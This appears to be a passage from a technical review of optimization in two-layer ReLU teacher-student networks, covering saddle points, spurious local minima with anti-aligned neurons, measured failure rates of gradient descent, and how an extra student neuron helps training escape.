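The mirror-image saddles need at least three input dimensions, and their angle and length vary with α. When the students point in opposite directions, they are never active on the same input, so each settles at its best length independently of the other. The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle in the table.

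The classification leaves out points where a student weight is exactly zero, because the loss has a kink there. A second theorem shows that gradient flow avoids both these points and the saddles from almost every starting point, whatever the size of the weights, and converges to the teacher's weights in either order. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Neither result covers teacher angles above 90 degrees.

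### The collapsed saddle at 90 degrees

Suppose the teacher neurons are perpendicular and both students point along the bisector, with lengths s₁ and s₂. Together they compute s max(0, u·x) with s = s₁ + s₂, exactly as one neuron of length s would. Each teacher neuron is 45 degrees from u, so the loss is

L = s²/4 − 2s g(45°) + ½ + g(90°)

The constant ½ + g(90°) is the loss of a network that always outputs zero, about 0.659. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = 4g(45°). Now

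g(45°) = (√2/2)(1 + 3π/4) / 2π ≈ 0.3777

so the lengths add up to about 1.511. Putting this back into the loss gives

L = ½ + g(90°) − 4g(45°)² ≈ 0.6592 − 0.5706 ≈ 0.0885

or 0.089 when rounded. Tian found the same point by another route, by following students that start out identical. That formula puts each student at 0.534 times the sum of the two teacher vectors, which makes each one 0.755 long.

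This is the lowest loss two students can reach while they share a direction, but they can lower it by separating. If two students of equal length each move by 0.1 perpendicular to u, in opposite directions within the teacher's plane, the loss drops from 0.0885 to 0.0831. The slope at the starting point is zero, so the loss falls only at second order, and a network very close to the saddle separates slowly.

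Because only s matters, these saddles form a line, along which one student gets longer as the other gets shorter. At the end of the line, one student has length zero. This point isn't a local minimum either, because growing that student in the direction of v₁ lowers the loss at a rate of 0.089 per unit of length.

### From a small start: collapse, stall, split

Training from small weights passes close to this saddle. While both students are tiny, their interaction term is negligible because it contains the product of their lengths. Each student therefore turns towards the direction that best matches the teacher as a whole. Li and colleagues prove that this direction is the bisector for any teacher angle up to about 127.5 degrees.

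Writing max(0, z) as z/2 + |z|/2 shows why. The linear part of the teacher's output is then ½(v₁ + v₂)·x, where v₁ + v₂ points along the bisector. The difference v₁ − v₂ affects only the absolute-value part, where its effect starts at second order. This requires the teacher's output weights to be equal, since otherwise v₁ − v₂ also appears in the linear part.

A neuron turns at a speed inversely proportional to its length, so tiny neurons line up almost at once. Small neurons also align early on finite datasets, where this can trap training permanently. Once both students point along the bisector, their total length s obeys ds/dt = r₊ − s, while the difference between their lengths stays constant. After five units of time, s is within 1% of r₊. Li and colleagues show that if the starting weights are small enough, of comparable length and not nearly opposite to the bisector, the network comes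 within any chosen distance of the saddle in a time that does not depend on how small the starting weights were.

Near the saddle, any difference between the students in the direction v₁ − v₂ grows like e^(μt), where

μ = 4 sin(α/2) / (π r₊)

For perpendicular teacher neurons, μ is about 0.596. Differences between the two students perpendicular to the teacher's plane also grow, but at half this rate. The difference inside the plane therefore tends to dominate, and the students move apart towards different teacher neurons.

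### How long the stall lasts

Li and colleagues define the escape time as the moment when the students' combined distance from the bisector axis first reaches a small fixed value. Let r be the average length of the starting weights, and let δ be the difference between the two students' starting components along the unit vector in the direction v₁ − v₂. Up to an error that stays bounded whatever the input dimension, the escape time is

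T ≈ (1/μ) log(r^μ / δ)

A rough calculation explains the form. While the students grow from length r to a length of order 1, their distance from the bisector axis grows roughly as the μ-th power of their length. Since μ is less than 1 for these teacher angles, the distance grows more slowly than the length, so the directions still converge. The students reach the saddle with a difference of about δ/r^μ. This difference then grows at rate μ, so it takes a time of (1/μ) log(r^μ/δ) to reach a fixed size.

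The theorem has several conditions, besides those on the teacher:

- the two starting weights have comparable lengths;
- r is well below 1/√d, by a margin that includes logarithmic factors;
- both students start with a positive component along the bisector;
- their components along v₁ − v₂ have opposite signs, and δ is at least of order r/√d, about the size of a single coordinate.

With independent Gaussian starting weights, the sign conditions alone hold in one run out of eight. When all the conditions hold and each starting weight has standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

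T ≈ (1/μ − 1) log(1/σ) + ½ log d

again up to a bounded error. For perpendicular teacher neurons, making the starting weights ten times smaller adds about 1.6 units of time, and multiplying the input dimension by 100 adds about 2.3. With gradient descent, the number of steps is roughly the time divided by the step size.

The stall gets much longer when the teacher neurons are close together. At an angle of 30 degrees, μ falls to about 0.17, and making the starting weights ten times smaller adds about 11 units of time instead of 1.6. But the loss at the collapsed saddle is then only about 0.004, because a single neuron along the bisector already approximates the teacher well. A loss that levels off at a small positive value may therefore still fall to zero later.

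Li and colleagues tested how training time depends on the dimension d, using random starting weights with standard deviation 0.0001 and averaging five runs for each setting. The escape time grew almost linearly with log d, with fitted slopes from 0.48 to 0.55, compared with the predicted 0.5. The time from the escape to the global minimum hardly changed with dimension.

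## What do the traps look like when the network has six or more neurons?

With two student neurons, training can stay near a saddle for a long time, but it eventually leaves. With six or more, it can get permanently stuck at a positive loss, even when the student has exactly as many neurons as the teacher. In these traps, one or more student neurons point away from the teacher neurons they would have to match, and the other student neurons tilt to compensate.

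### What Safran and Shamir proved

The theorem of Safran and Shamir concerns a teacher with m neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The student has n neurons, all output weights equal 1, and the inputs are Gaussian in m dimensions. The population loss then has spurious local minima in these cases:

- n = m, for every m from 6 to 20;
- n = m + 1, for m = 8 and for every m from 10 to 19.

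The second list has a gap at m = 9 because the proof has to start from a point that gradient descent found, and 1,000 runs at that size produced none. Traps of that size probably exist too. Huang and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs for each size, and 0.75% of them ended at a local minimum.

A corollary extends the result to inputs of any dimension d above m and to random teachers. Adding zeros to every weight vector turns a trap in m dimensions into a trap in d dimensions, because directions outside the teacher's span affect the loss only through the students' components in those directions. If the teacher's weight vectors are independent Gaussian draws, the same minima exist with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows.

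The second extension works because random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular and almost equally long. After rotation and rescaling, the loss for a random teacher is therefore a slightly distorted copy of the loss for a perpendicular one. A trap has strictly higher loss all around it, so a small enough distortion cannot remove it. The argument gives no practical estimate of how many dimensions are enough, but simulations suggest a few hundred. When Huang and colleagues trained students on random teachers in 196, 392 and 784 dimensions, the final losses clustered around the values for perpendicular teachers, more tightly as the dimension grew.

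### The computer-assisted proof

The gradient of the population loss has an explicit formula, but nobody had a formula for the points where it is zero, so Safran and Shamir used gradient descent to find candidate minima. They started from random weights, used a step size of 0.1, and stopped when the gradient for each neuron had length at most 10⁻⁹. They then had to prove that a true minimum lies close to the stopping point.

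The test described earlier for points where the slope is nearly zero does this with three bounds: ε on the length of the gradient, λ on the smallest Hessian eigenvalue and B on the third derivatives. If 9λ² ≥ 25Bε, there is a local minimum within the distance

r = (3λ − √(9λ² − 25Bε)) / 2B

of the stopping point. When ε is tiny, r is roughly 2ε/λ.

Rounding errors would invalidate such a proof, so Safran and Shamir computed the bounds with software that guarantees its precision. The gradient bound takes only elementary arithmetic, but the eigenvalue bound is harder. They first used ordinary software to factor the Hessian approximately as UDUᵀ, where D contains the eigenvalues and U the matching directions. They then used exact arithmetic to bound how far this product is from the true Hessian, and how far the columns of U are from being perpendicular. By Weyl's inequality, changing a symmetric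 matrix moves no eigenvalue by more than the size of the change. Subtracting the total error from the smallest entry of D therefore gives a guaranteed lower bound on the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue.

For the third derivatives, they prove that

B = n(√2 (n − 1)(p + q) + m) / (πp²)

is large enough, where p and q are the lengths of the shortest and longest student neurons in the region considered. The region's size depends on B and B depends on the region. They break the circle by fixing a region in advance, computing B there, and checking that r comes out smaller. They also check that no neuron inside the ball is zero and that no two coincide, because the loss is not smooth at such points.

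For the six-neuron trap below, B is about 59 and λ is at least 0.004699, so the argument works for any gradient with norm below about 10⁻⁷. The ball has radius 1.12 × 10⁻⁷, and the loss changes by less than 10⁻¹² inside it, so the minimum there is spurious.

### The six-neuron trap

Three of Safran and Shamir's 1,000 runs with six neurons ended in a trap, and all three reached the same point apart from the order of the neurons. Each row of the table lists one student neuron's components along the six teacher directions.

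| Student neuron | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −0.6015 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 | 0.2245 |
| w₂ | 0.3080 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| w₃ | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| w₄ | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 |
| w₅ | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 | −0.0504 |
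| w₆ | 0.3080 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | −0.0504 | 0.9867 |

Five student neurons nearly match their targets, but each tilts about 18 degrees towards v₁, the one teacher direction that no student neuron covers. The first neuron points mostly away from v₁, at an angle of 140 degrees, and has a length of only 0.78. The loss is about 0.025, compared with zero for a perfect copy of the teacher.

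The smallest trap found with an extra neuron has eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons. Seven student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron. The other two point away from the eighth teacher neuron, with components of −0.19 and −0.49 along it. The loss is about 0.021.

### Why no small change helps

Reversing a ReLU neuron does less damage than one might expect, because

max(0, −z) = max(0, z) − z

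A student neuron with weights −v₁ computes the correct output minus v₁·x, and the other neurons can add most of that linear function back.

The student weights in the table nearly reproduce the linear part of the teacher's output. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the linear part of a network's output is the dot product of x with half the sum of its weight vectors. The teacher's sum has a component of 1 along every direction vᵢ. The student's sum has a component of −0.6015 + 5 × 0.3080 = 0.9385 along v₁ and 1.0096 along each of the others. This small mismatch accounts for only about 0.0005 of the loss of 0.025. Nearly all the rest comes from the absolute values, because the tilted neurons bend in slightly the wrong places.

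Correcting only w₁, or only the other five neurons, makes the loss much worse. If w₁ became v₁ and the other five stayed as they are, the loss would rise from 0.025 to 0.38, because the network would then count v₁·x twice. If instead the other five matched their targets exactly and w₁ stayed as it is, the loss would be 0.39. All six neurons have to change together to reach the teacher, and every path there begins with a rise in the loss.

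The forces on w₁ balance in the same way. For a student neuron w and another neuron v at an angle θ to it, the gradient of the average product of their outputs with respect to w is

(|v| sin θ · w/|w| + (π − θ) v) / 2π

The first term only changes the length of w. The second can turn it, and its factor (π − θ)/2π is the share of inputs on which both neurons are active. The teacher neuron v₁ and the student neuron w₁ are both active on 11% of inputs, so v₁ attracts w₁ with a strength of only 0.11. Each of the other five student neurons is active together with w₁ on 25% of inputs and has a component of 0.308 along v₁, so together they repel w₁ from that direction with a strength of 0.38. The net force on w₁ is −0.27 along v₁ and +0.10 along each other teacher direction. These values are proportional to the components of w₁, so the force doesn't turn the neuron.

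Huang and colleagues call this the compensation mechanism. They found that the compensation required grows with the number of anti-aligned neurons, and that with too many the arrangement is no longer stable. They also found anti-aligned neurons in 12-neuron networks with leaky ReLU, for which the same identity holds with a slightly larger multiple of z. A few runs with the error function, a smooth S-shaped activation, produced none. This fits the mechanism, since reversing such a neuron flips the sign of its whole output, which no linear function can correct.

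If the network had its own linear term, a reversed neuron could fit its teacher neuron exactly without the other neurons, because a ReLU neuron with weight vector −v₁ plus the linear function v₁·x equals the teacher neuron with weight vector v₁. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with a trained linear term, every local minimum with non-negative output weights is an exact fit, provided the teacher's weight vectors all lie in one plane. The theorem does not cover six perpendicular teacher neurons, because their weight vectors do not lie in one plane.

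### The symmetry that traps keep

The table contains only five different numbers. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, explain this pattern by symmetry. The teacher's weight vectors lie along the coordinate axes, and the student's weights form a matrix with one row per neuron, as above. Reordering the rows or the columns of this matrix doesn't change the loss. For the columns, this is because Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after the axes are renamed, and the teacher's neurons only change places.

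The perfect solution, the identity matrix, stays the same when its rows and columns are reordered in the same way. With six neurons, there are 720 such reorderings. The trap stays the same under the 120 that keep the anti-aligned neuron in place and reorder only the other five. No group of reorderings lies strictly between these 120 and the full 720, so in this sense the trap loses as little of the perfect solution's symmetry as possible without keeping all of it. Arjevani and Field call this the principle of least symmetry breaking.

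In experiments, making half the teacher neurons twice as long, which reduces the teacher's symmetry, changed the shapes of the student's critical points as the principle predicted. Similar patterns appeared with leaky ReLU, with the smooth activation softplus, and with inputs whose coordinates were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, but not with inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The principle describes the points that training finds, and it doesn't rule out less symmetric minima elsewhere.

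Symmetry also makes the traps far easier to calculate. At a point with a given symmetry, the gradient has that symmetry too. A critical point with one anti-aligned neuron therefore only has to satisfy five equations in five unknowns, however many neurons the network has. The number of neurons appears in these equations only as a coefficient, so it can take fractional values.

### Loss and curvature as the network grows

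Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, solved such equations as power series in the size of the network. Their student and teacher networks each have d neurons and d input dimensions, and they train the student's output weights too. They prove that the following families of minima exist for every d ≥ 9, which confirms Safran and Shamir's expectation that the traps persist beyond 20 neurons.

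| Anti-aligned neurons | Loss for large d | Copies per copy of the global minimum |
|---|---|---|
| none (global minimum) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.297/d | d |
| 2 | 0.595/d | d(d − 1)/2 |
| 3 | 0.892/d | d(d − 1)(d − 2)/6 |
| d − 2 | approaches 0.182 | d(d − 1)/2 |
| d − 1 | approaches 0.182 | d |
| d | approaches 0.182 | 1 |

The exact values behind the table are (½ − 2/π²)/d for each anti-aligned neuron in the upper rows and ½ − 1/π for the limit in the lower rows. In large networks with one anti-aligned neuron, each of the d − 1 aligned neurons compensates by tilting towards the uncovered direction by about 2/d. These tilts add up to almost 2, the amount needed to turn a −1 into a +1.

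Treating d as continuous gives an explanation for the threshold of six. The critical point with one anti-aligned neuron also exists in smaller networks, but there it is a saddle. It becomes a minimum at d ≈ 5.71, so six is the first whole number at which it can trap training. Just past the point where a downhill direction disappears, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue should be positive but close to zero. At the traps Safran and Shamir found, it averaged only 0.0047 for six neurons, 0.014 for seven and about 0.038 for sixteen.

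For large d, the curvature at a trap is almost the same as at the global minimum. With the output weights fixed at 1, the Hessian has d² eigenvalues. About half are close to 0.091 and almost all the others are close to 0.409. Of the rest, d − 1 are close to 0.25 and d + 1 grow in proportion to d. Arjevani and Field prove that these eigenvalues are the same for the global minimum and for all the spurious families in the table, up to differences of order 1/√d.

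The formula for the Hessian makes this less surprising. The curvature from a student neuron and its own target is proportional to the sine of the angle between them, which is zero when they point in the same direction or in opposite directions. In every family, the student neurons also become perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Flatness measured only by the Hessian's eigenvalues therefore cannot be used to distinguish good minima from bad ones here. This weakens, at least in this setting, the popular idea that training ends at good solutions because they are flatter.

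### Hidden minima

The lower rows of the table describe minima where most or all of the neurons are anti-aligned. Arjevani calls these minima hidden because, in practice, gradient methods that start from ordinary random weights never seem to end there, although they do end at the minima with only a few anti-aligned neurons. Hidden minima are therefore only some of the spurious minima.

Neither the initial loss nor the leading terms of the Hessian's eigenvalues explain the difference. The initial loss is at least ten times higher than the loss at either kind of minimum, and the Hessian eigenvalues at the two kinds agree up to order 1/√d. Arjevani therefore computed the next term in each eigenvalue and studied the lowest route out of each minimum. This route is the curve formed by the lowest-loss point at each small distance from the minimum, and it leaves the minimum in the direction of the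 eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

The smallest eigenvalue is about 0.091 − 1/(π√d) at a hidden minimum and about 0.091 − 1/(π²√d) at the minimum with one anti-aligned neuron. With 100 neurons, these are 0.059 and 0.081. At that size, the hidden minimum with every neuron anti-aligned has its smallest curvature in 4,851 directions, while the minimum with one anti-aligned neuron has its smallest curvature in 98. The lowest route out of a hidden minimum must set at least two more neurons apart from the rest, whereas only one more needs to be set apart at the minimum with one anti-aligned neuron.

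These results distinguish the two kinds of minimum by their immediate surroundings, but they don't explain why training from random weights never reaches the hidden ones, which depends on the landscape much further away. Arjevani also followed such routes numerically to find how far away the next critical point was. From the minimum with one anti-aligned neuron, the distance was 0.31 for 7 neurons, 0.81 for 20 and 0.99 for 100, where each teacher neuron has length 1, so the trap is more isolated in larger networks.

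### Families ordered by anti-aligned neurons

Huang and colleagues find the same minima using the physics of systems with many interacting parts. They replace the weights with two tables of overlaps. R contains the products wᵢ·vⱼ between student and teacher neurons, and Q contains the products wᵢ·wⱼ between student neurons. In the six-neuron trap, the anti-aligned neuron has an overlap of −0.60 with its own target and 0.61 with itself.

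Under gradient flow, the rate at which these overlaps change depends only on their current values and on the fixed overlaps among the teacher neurons, so they follow a closed set of differential equations. Setting the rates to zero gives exact conditions for a stationary point, and these conditions do not depend on the input dimension. With 17 student and 17 teacher neurons, there are 442 overlaps to solve for.

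To make this manageable, they divide the student neurons into k₁ anti-aligned and 17 − k₁ aligned ones and assume that all neurons within a group behave alike. The 442 overlaps then take only 11 values, which 11 equations determine. The assumption comes from simulations, in which the squared lengths of the neurons at the end of training fell into two separate clusters. Arjevani and Field identified the same symmetry, and k₁ = 1 corresponds to the six-neuron trap.

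Each value of k₁ gives a family of minima with its own loss, which rises with k₁. To test the predictions, Huang and colleagues ran gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with 17 neurons. The final losses clustered at separate levels that matched those calculated from the equations. Because a solution of the equations could be a saddle, they also made small random changes to the weights at several solutions and continued training. At matched width, training returned to the same point.

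The families also help explain why the average loss of Safran and Shamir's trapped runs rose from 0.020 with nine neurons to 0.033 with twenty, even though the loss of any one family falls as 1/d. The average probably rose because larger networks tend to end up with more anti-aligned neurons. In the simulations with 17 neurons, about twice as many runs stopped with two or more anti-aligned neurons as with one.

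## How often does gradient descent end in a trap?

When the student and teacher have the same number of neurons and the teacher's neurons are perpendicular, gradient descent from random weights nearly always succeeds with six neurons and nearly always fails with twenty. Adding one or two neurons to the student makes success much more likely.

### Counting stuck runs

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for every pairing of teacher and student networks up to 20 neurons in which the student was at least as wide as the teacher. They used the standard Xavier initialization, drawing each weight from a Gaussian with variance 1/m, where m is the number of inputs. Each student neuron's weight vector therefore started with a length of about 1, like a teacher neuron's. They used the same step size (0.1) and stopping limit on the gradient (10⁻⁹) as in their proof.

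Safran and Shamir counted a run as a success if it ended with a loss below 0.001. They applied their computer-assisted test to the other runs and counted a run as stuck only if they could prove that a spurious minimum lay next to the stopping point. Any cutoff between 0.001 and 0.01 would give the same successes, because no run ended with a loss in that range.

| Teacher neurons | Stuck, same width | Stuck, one extra neuron | Stuck, two extra neurons |
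|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |
| 20 | 94% | not run | not run |

A single extra neuron helps less as the teacher grows. It removes almost every failure for a 10-neuron teacher but only about half for a 19-neuron teacher. With two or more extra neurons, none of the 171,000 runs got stuck.

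Those zero failures are weaker evidence than they look, because 1,000 runs at each size would often miss a failure rate below about 0.3%. They also don't show that spurious minima are absent, since Zimmermann and colleagues construct a three-neuron teacher for which a spurious minimum exists at every student width of three or more.

A stuck student still approximates the teacher fairly well. At 20 neurons, the stuck runs had an average loss of 0.033, compared with 0.91 for the best linear function plus a constant and 3.41 for always predicting the teacher's average output. On average, they therefore left about 1% of the variation in the teacher's output unexplained.

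### Where the stuck runs end up

Huang and colleagues used their overlap equations to follow gradient flow from 10,000 random starts for each network size. For a teacher with 17 perpendicular neurons, they sorted the final states by the number of anti-aligned student neurons. A final state with none is at the global minimum.

| Anti-aligned neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
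|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The columns for 17 and 18 students do not add up to 100% because the table stops at four anti-aligned neurons. With 18 students, almost 19% of the runs are missing. Some of these had not settled. Most of the rest probably ended in minima with five or six anti-aligned neurons, which Huang and colleagues found at this size.

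Adding one neuron eliminates the state with one anti-aligned neuron, where more than a quarter of the runs ended at matched width, but makes states with four anti-aligned neurons slightly more common.

With 19 student neurons, 36 of the 10,000 runs still got stuck. At that rate, Safran and Shamir would have had about a 3% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs. For a 20-neuron teacher, Huang and colleagues again saw some runs settle at a positive loss with 22 students, a size that Safran and Shamir did not try. Adding two neurons is therefore very effective at these sizes but does not guarantee success.

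### Why the two studies disagree about one extra neuron

At matched width, the failure rates in the two studies differ by less than four percentage points at every size except 13 neurons, where Safran and Shamir report 73% and Huang and colleagues 63.87%. With one extra neuron the gaps are much larger:

| Teacher neurons | Stuck, Safran and Shamir | Stuck, Huang and colleagues | Unclassified, Huang and colleagues |
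|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.93% | 0.81% |
| 13 | 1.5% | 8.37% | 4.17% |
| 15 | 10.1% | 18.12% | 6.52% |
| 17 | 20.9% | 36.88% | 5.62% |
| 19 | 49.1% | 51.46% | 4.30% |

Chance cannot explain the 16-point gap for the 17-neuron teacher, because the standard error of Safran and Shamir's figure is about 1.3 points. Unclassified runs don't explain it either, because the 36.88% already excludes them. Another 2.4% of Safran and Shamir's runs at this size stopped at a positive loss but failed their test, and adding those raises their figure only to 23.3%.

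The stopping rules differ far more. Huang's (2026) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, gives the rule used for the newer figures. A run counts as a global minimum if its loss is below 0.001. Otherwise, it counts as a local minimum if every overlap is changing at a rate below 0.001, and as unclassified if not. The threshold for the rate of change is a million times looser than Safran and Shamir's limit on the gradient, and no proof follows to confirm the classification.

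A loose gradient threshold matters more when the landscape is flatter, as it is with an extra neuron. At the traps Safran and Shamir found for teachers of 17 to 19 neurons, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue averaged about 0.038 when the student had the same width as the teacher and about 0.007 when it had one extra neuron. Along a direction with curvature 0.007, the slope stays below 0.001 up to a distance of about 0.14 from the stationary point. A run could therefore be counted as stuck while its loss is still slowly falling.

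The figures in Huang and colleagues' paper vary in a way that fits this explanation. For the 17-neuron teacher, the paper gives three similar success rates for plain gradient descent with 17 student neurons: 13.09%, 13.18% and 13.25%. With 18, the rates are 57.50%, 59.29% and 64.18%, too wide a spread for samples of 10,000. With 19, one table has 99.63% and another 77.50%. Safran and Shamir's 1,000 successes at that size fit only the higher rate, so the lower one probably includes runs that had not finished. Runs with an extra neuron had a limit of 12 million steps.

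The two studies also use different starting weights. Huang and colleagues draw standard normal weights in d dimensions and divide by √d, so their student neurons, like Safran and Shamir's, start with length about 1, but most of that length lies outside the teacher's directions. With d = 784, the largest input dimension in their simulations, a student neuron's component along each teacher neuron is typically about 0.04 at the start, compared with about 0.24 in Safran and Shamir's runs with 17 inputs. The two studies nearly agree at matched width, so the starting weights evidently matter little there, but they could matter more when an extra neuron changes which traps are stable.

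The thesis and the appendices thus rule out sampling error and unclassified runs as causes of the gap, but they don't show how much of it comes from the stopping rule and how much from the starts. Neither the stopping rule nor the starts explain why the gap nearly disappears for the 19-neuron teacher. Running Huang's starts under Safran and Shamir's stopping rule would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, the failure rate for 18 student neurons and 17 teacher neurons is best taken to be between 21% and 37%.

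### Starting again

If each run fails independently with probability q, then r runs all fail with probability qʳ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, r must be at least log 0.05 / log q.

When the teacher and student both have 20 neurons, the failure rate q is 0.94 and 49 runs are enough. If the 0.9% of runs that Safran and Shamir could not verify also count as failures, the number of runs rises to 58. With 19 teacher neurons, a student of the same width fails in 93.4% of runs and needs 44 runs, while a student with one extra neuron fails in 49.1% and needs only 5. The extra neuron adds about 8% more neuron pairs to the gradient formula, so widening the student takes much less computation than restarting it, unless the wider student needs many times more steps per run.

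Restarting also scales badly. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the success rate at matched width fell from 21.81% at 15 neurons to 5.21% at 20, or by about a quarter with each added neuron. If that rate of decline continued beyond 20 neurons, which is a guess, the success rate at 30 would be about 0.3%, and a 95% chance of at least one success would take roughly 1,000 runs.

The calculation assumes that we can tell when a run has succeeded, as we can when a teacher network generates the labels. On an ordinary dataset we usually can't, so restarting gives us only the best of several runs.

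### A network with two possible outcomes

For one small convolutional network, a proof replaces the simulations. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, study a network that splits its input into k separate patches Z₁, …, Zₖ and applies the same weight vector w, called a filter, to each:

f = a₁ max(0, w·Z₁) + … + aₖ max(0, w·Zₖ)

The teacher has the same form, with filter w* and output weights a*. The inputs are Gaussian, and gradient descent trains both the student's filter and its output weights. Du and colleagues divide the filter by its length, so only its direction matters.

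Let φ be the angle between the student's filter and the teacher's. The gradient turns the student's filter towards w* if the dot product a·a* is positive and away from it if the product is negative. Training can therefore settle in only two ways, unless a·a* is exactly zero. Either φ reaches zero and the student matches the teacher, or φ reaches 180 degrees and the output weights settle at the best values for a reversed filter. This second outcome is a spurious local minimum.

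Du and colleagues draw the filter's direction at random and the output weights from a small ball around zero. They prove that, with a small enough step size, gradient descent recovers the teacher if the starting filter is within 90 degrees of w* and a·a* is positive. Flipping the sign of the filter, the output weights, or both gives three more starts, and one of the four always meets these conditions. A single random start therefore succeeds with probability at least one quarter, and trying all four always recovers the teacher.

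They also prove the opposite result for teachers whose output weights nearly cancel, meaning that the square of the weights' sum is tiny compared with the sum of their squares. With high probability, one of the four starts leads to the spurious minimum, so a single run ends there with a probability of roughly a quarter or more, whatever the network's size.

If the teacher's output weights add up to exactly zero, gradient descent is equally likely to succeed or end in a trap. Du and colleagues draw the student's initial output weights from a ball whose radius is proportional to the size of that sum, so here the weights all start at zero. The first step moves them in the direction of a* if φ is below 90 degrees and in the opposite direction if φ is above 90 degrees. With a random filter, φ is equally likely to be above or below 90 degrees. In their simulations, with 5,000 starts per setting,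 the success rate was 0.50 for every number of patches from 25 to 100.

Gradient descent succeeds more often when the output weights cancel less. With 25 patches, the success rate was 73% when the square of the weights' sum was 4 times the sum of their squares, and 100% when it was 9 times. With 100 patches, the rates at the same ratios were 57% and 63%. At least one of the four sign choices always succeeds, so four runs are enough at any size, whereas the number of restarts needed for perpendicular teachers grows with size.

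### Other teachers, other data

Almost all the percentages above come from one idealized setting. The networks have at most 22 neurons, the inputs are Gaussian and unlimited in number, the teacher neurons are perpendicular to each other and equal in length, and every output weight is 1. Relaxing only the last condition makes little difference for networks of the same width. When Huang and colleagues also trained the output weights of 17 students, 13.24% of runs reached the global minimum.

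Changing the teacher matters much more. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained students on large finite datasets by gradient flow, with trainable output weights and constant terms. They counted a run as successful only if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. Their teachers had 2 to 16 neurons and came from three distributions:

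- directions spread as far apart as possible, with half the output weights +1 and half −1;
- random Gaussian directions with no constant terms and random signs on the output weights;
- directions within a narrow cone, with different constant terms and every output weight +1.

In almost all the simulations, students matched the spread-out teachers most often and the narrow-cone teachers least often. Students succeeded less often when the teacher had more neurons and more often when the input had more dimensions. Teachers from the same distribution also varied widely in difficulty, so the failure rate measured on one teacher may be a poor guide to the rate for another of the same size.

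A single neuron almost always learns to match its teacher on unlimited Gaussian inputs, but it can fail on finite data. Sandbrink and colleagues simulated neurons with a constant term on a finite dataset. Neurons that started at too large an angle to the teacher often turned further away. Their kinks then moved beyond the edge of the data, so they either output zero on every example or were linear on all of them. Neurons whose output weight started with the wrong sign never matched the teacher.

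The signs of the teacher's output weights also matter on unlimited Gaussian data. Sandbrink and colleagues analyzed two student and two teacher neurons, with the students' output weights always at their optimal values. If both teacher output weights are +1, the only local minima are global. If one is +1 and the other −1, there are spurious minima in which both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron, even when the teacher neurons are perpendicular. Gradient descent reaches these minima from fewer starting points as the angle between the teacher neurons grows.

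Adding a few extra neurons does not always let the student match the teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier experiments with hard-to-learn teachers, which students twice as wide rarely matched.

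## Why does adding one or two neurons help so much?

An extra neuron lets gradient descent escape many of the spurious local minima that exist when the student has the same width as the teacher. At those minima, no small change to the student's weights lowers the loss. In a wider student, two neurons can together compute what one did before, and moving their weights apart often lowers the loss immediately.

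### Splitting a neuron

Suppose a student network with as many neurons as the teacher is at a spurious local minimum, and one of its neurons, w, is replaced with two neurons, aw and (1 − a)w, where a is between 0 and 1. The network's output doesn't change, because the outputs of the two new neurons add up to the output of w. The new point is still a critical point. When all output weights equal 1, a neuron's gradient is the average of (f(x) − f*(x)) x, counting inputs on which the neuron is inactive as zero. This average depends on the neuron's direction but not on its length. Both new neurons point the same way as w, whose gradient was zero, so their gradients are zero too.

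Suppose one copy moves by εu and the other by −εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to w and ε is small. On most inputs the copies are both active or both inactive, and the two changes cancel. On inputs close to the plane w·x = 0, where w switches on, only one copy is active, and the pair outputs slightly more than w did. Separating the copies therefore adds a low ridge to the network's output along that plane.

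The ridge's height and width are both proportional to ε, so it changes the loss by order ε². The loss falls if the student's output along the plane is too low on average, with each input weighted by (u·x)², and rises if the output is too high. Splitting a neuron can therefore preserve a minimum or turn it into a saddle, as Zimmermann and colleagues note.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, derive the Hessian after a split. It implies that the loss changes by

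½ε²λ (1/a + 1/(1 − a)), with λ = uᵀH′u

Here H′ is the neuron's own block of the original Hessian with ½ subtracted from each diagonal entry. The ½ is the curvature that comes from changing the neuron's own output, and it cancels when the two copies move in opposite directions. A spurious local minimum can therefore have only positive curvature before the split and a direction of negative curvature after it.

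In the six-neuron trap, for example, λ is negative in every direction perpendicular to the anti-aligned neuron w₁, and its lowest value is about −0.09. If w₁ splits into equal halves, moving them by ε in opposite directions along the line where λ is lowest reduces the loss by about 0.18ε². One half turns towards v₁, the uncovered teacher direction, and the other turns further away.

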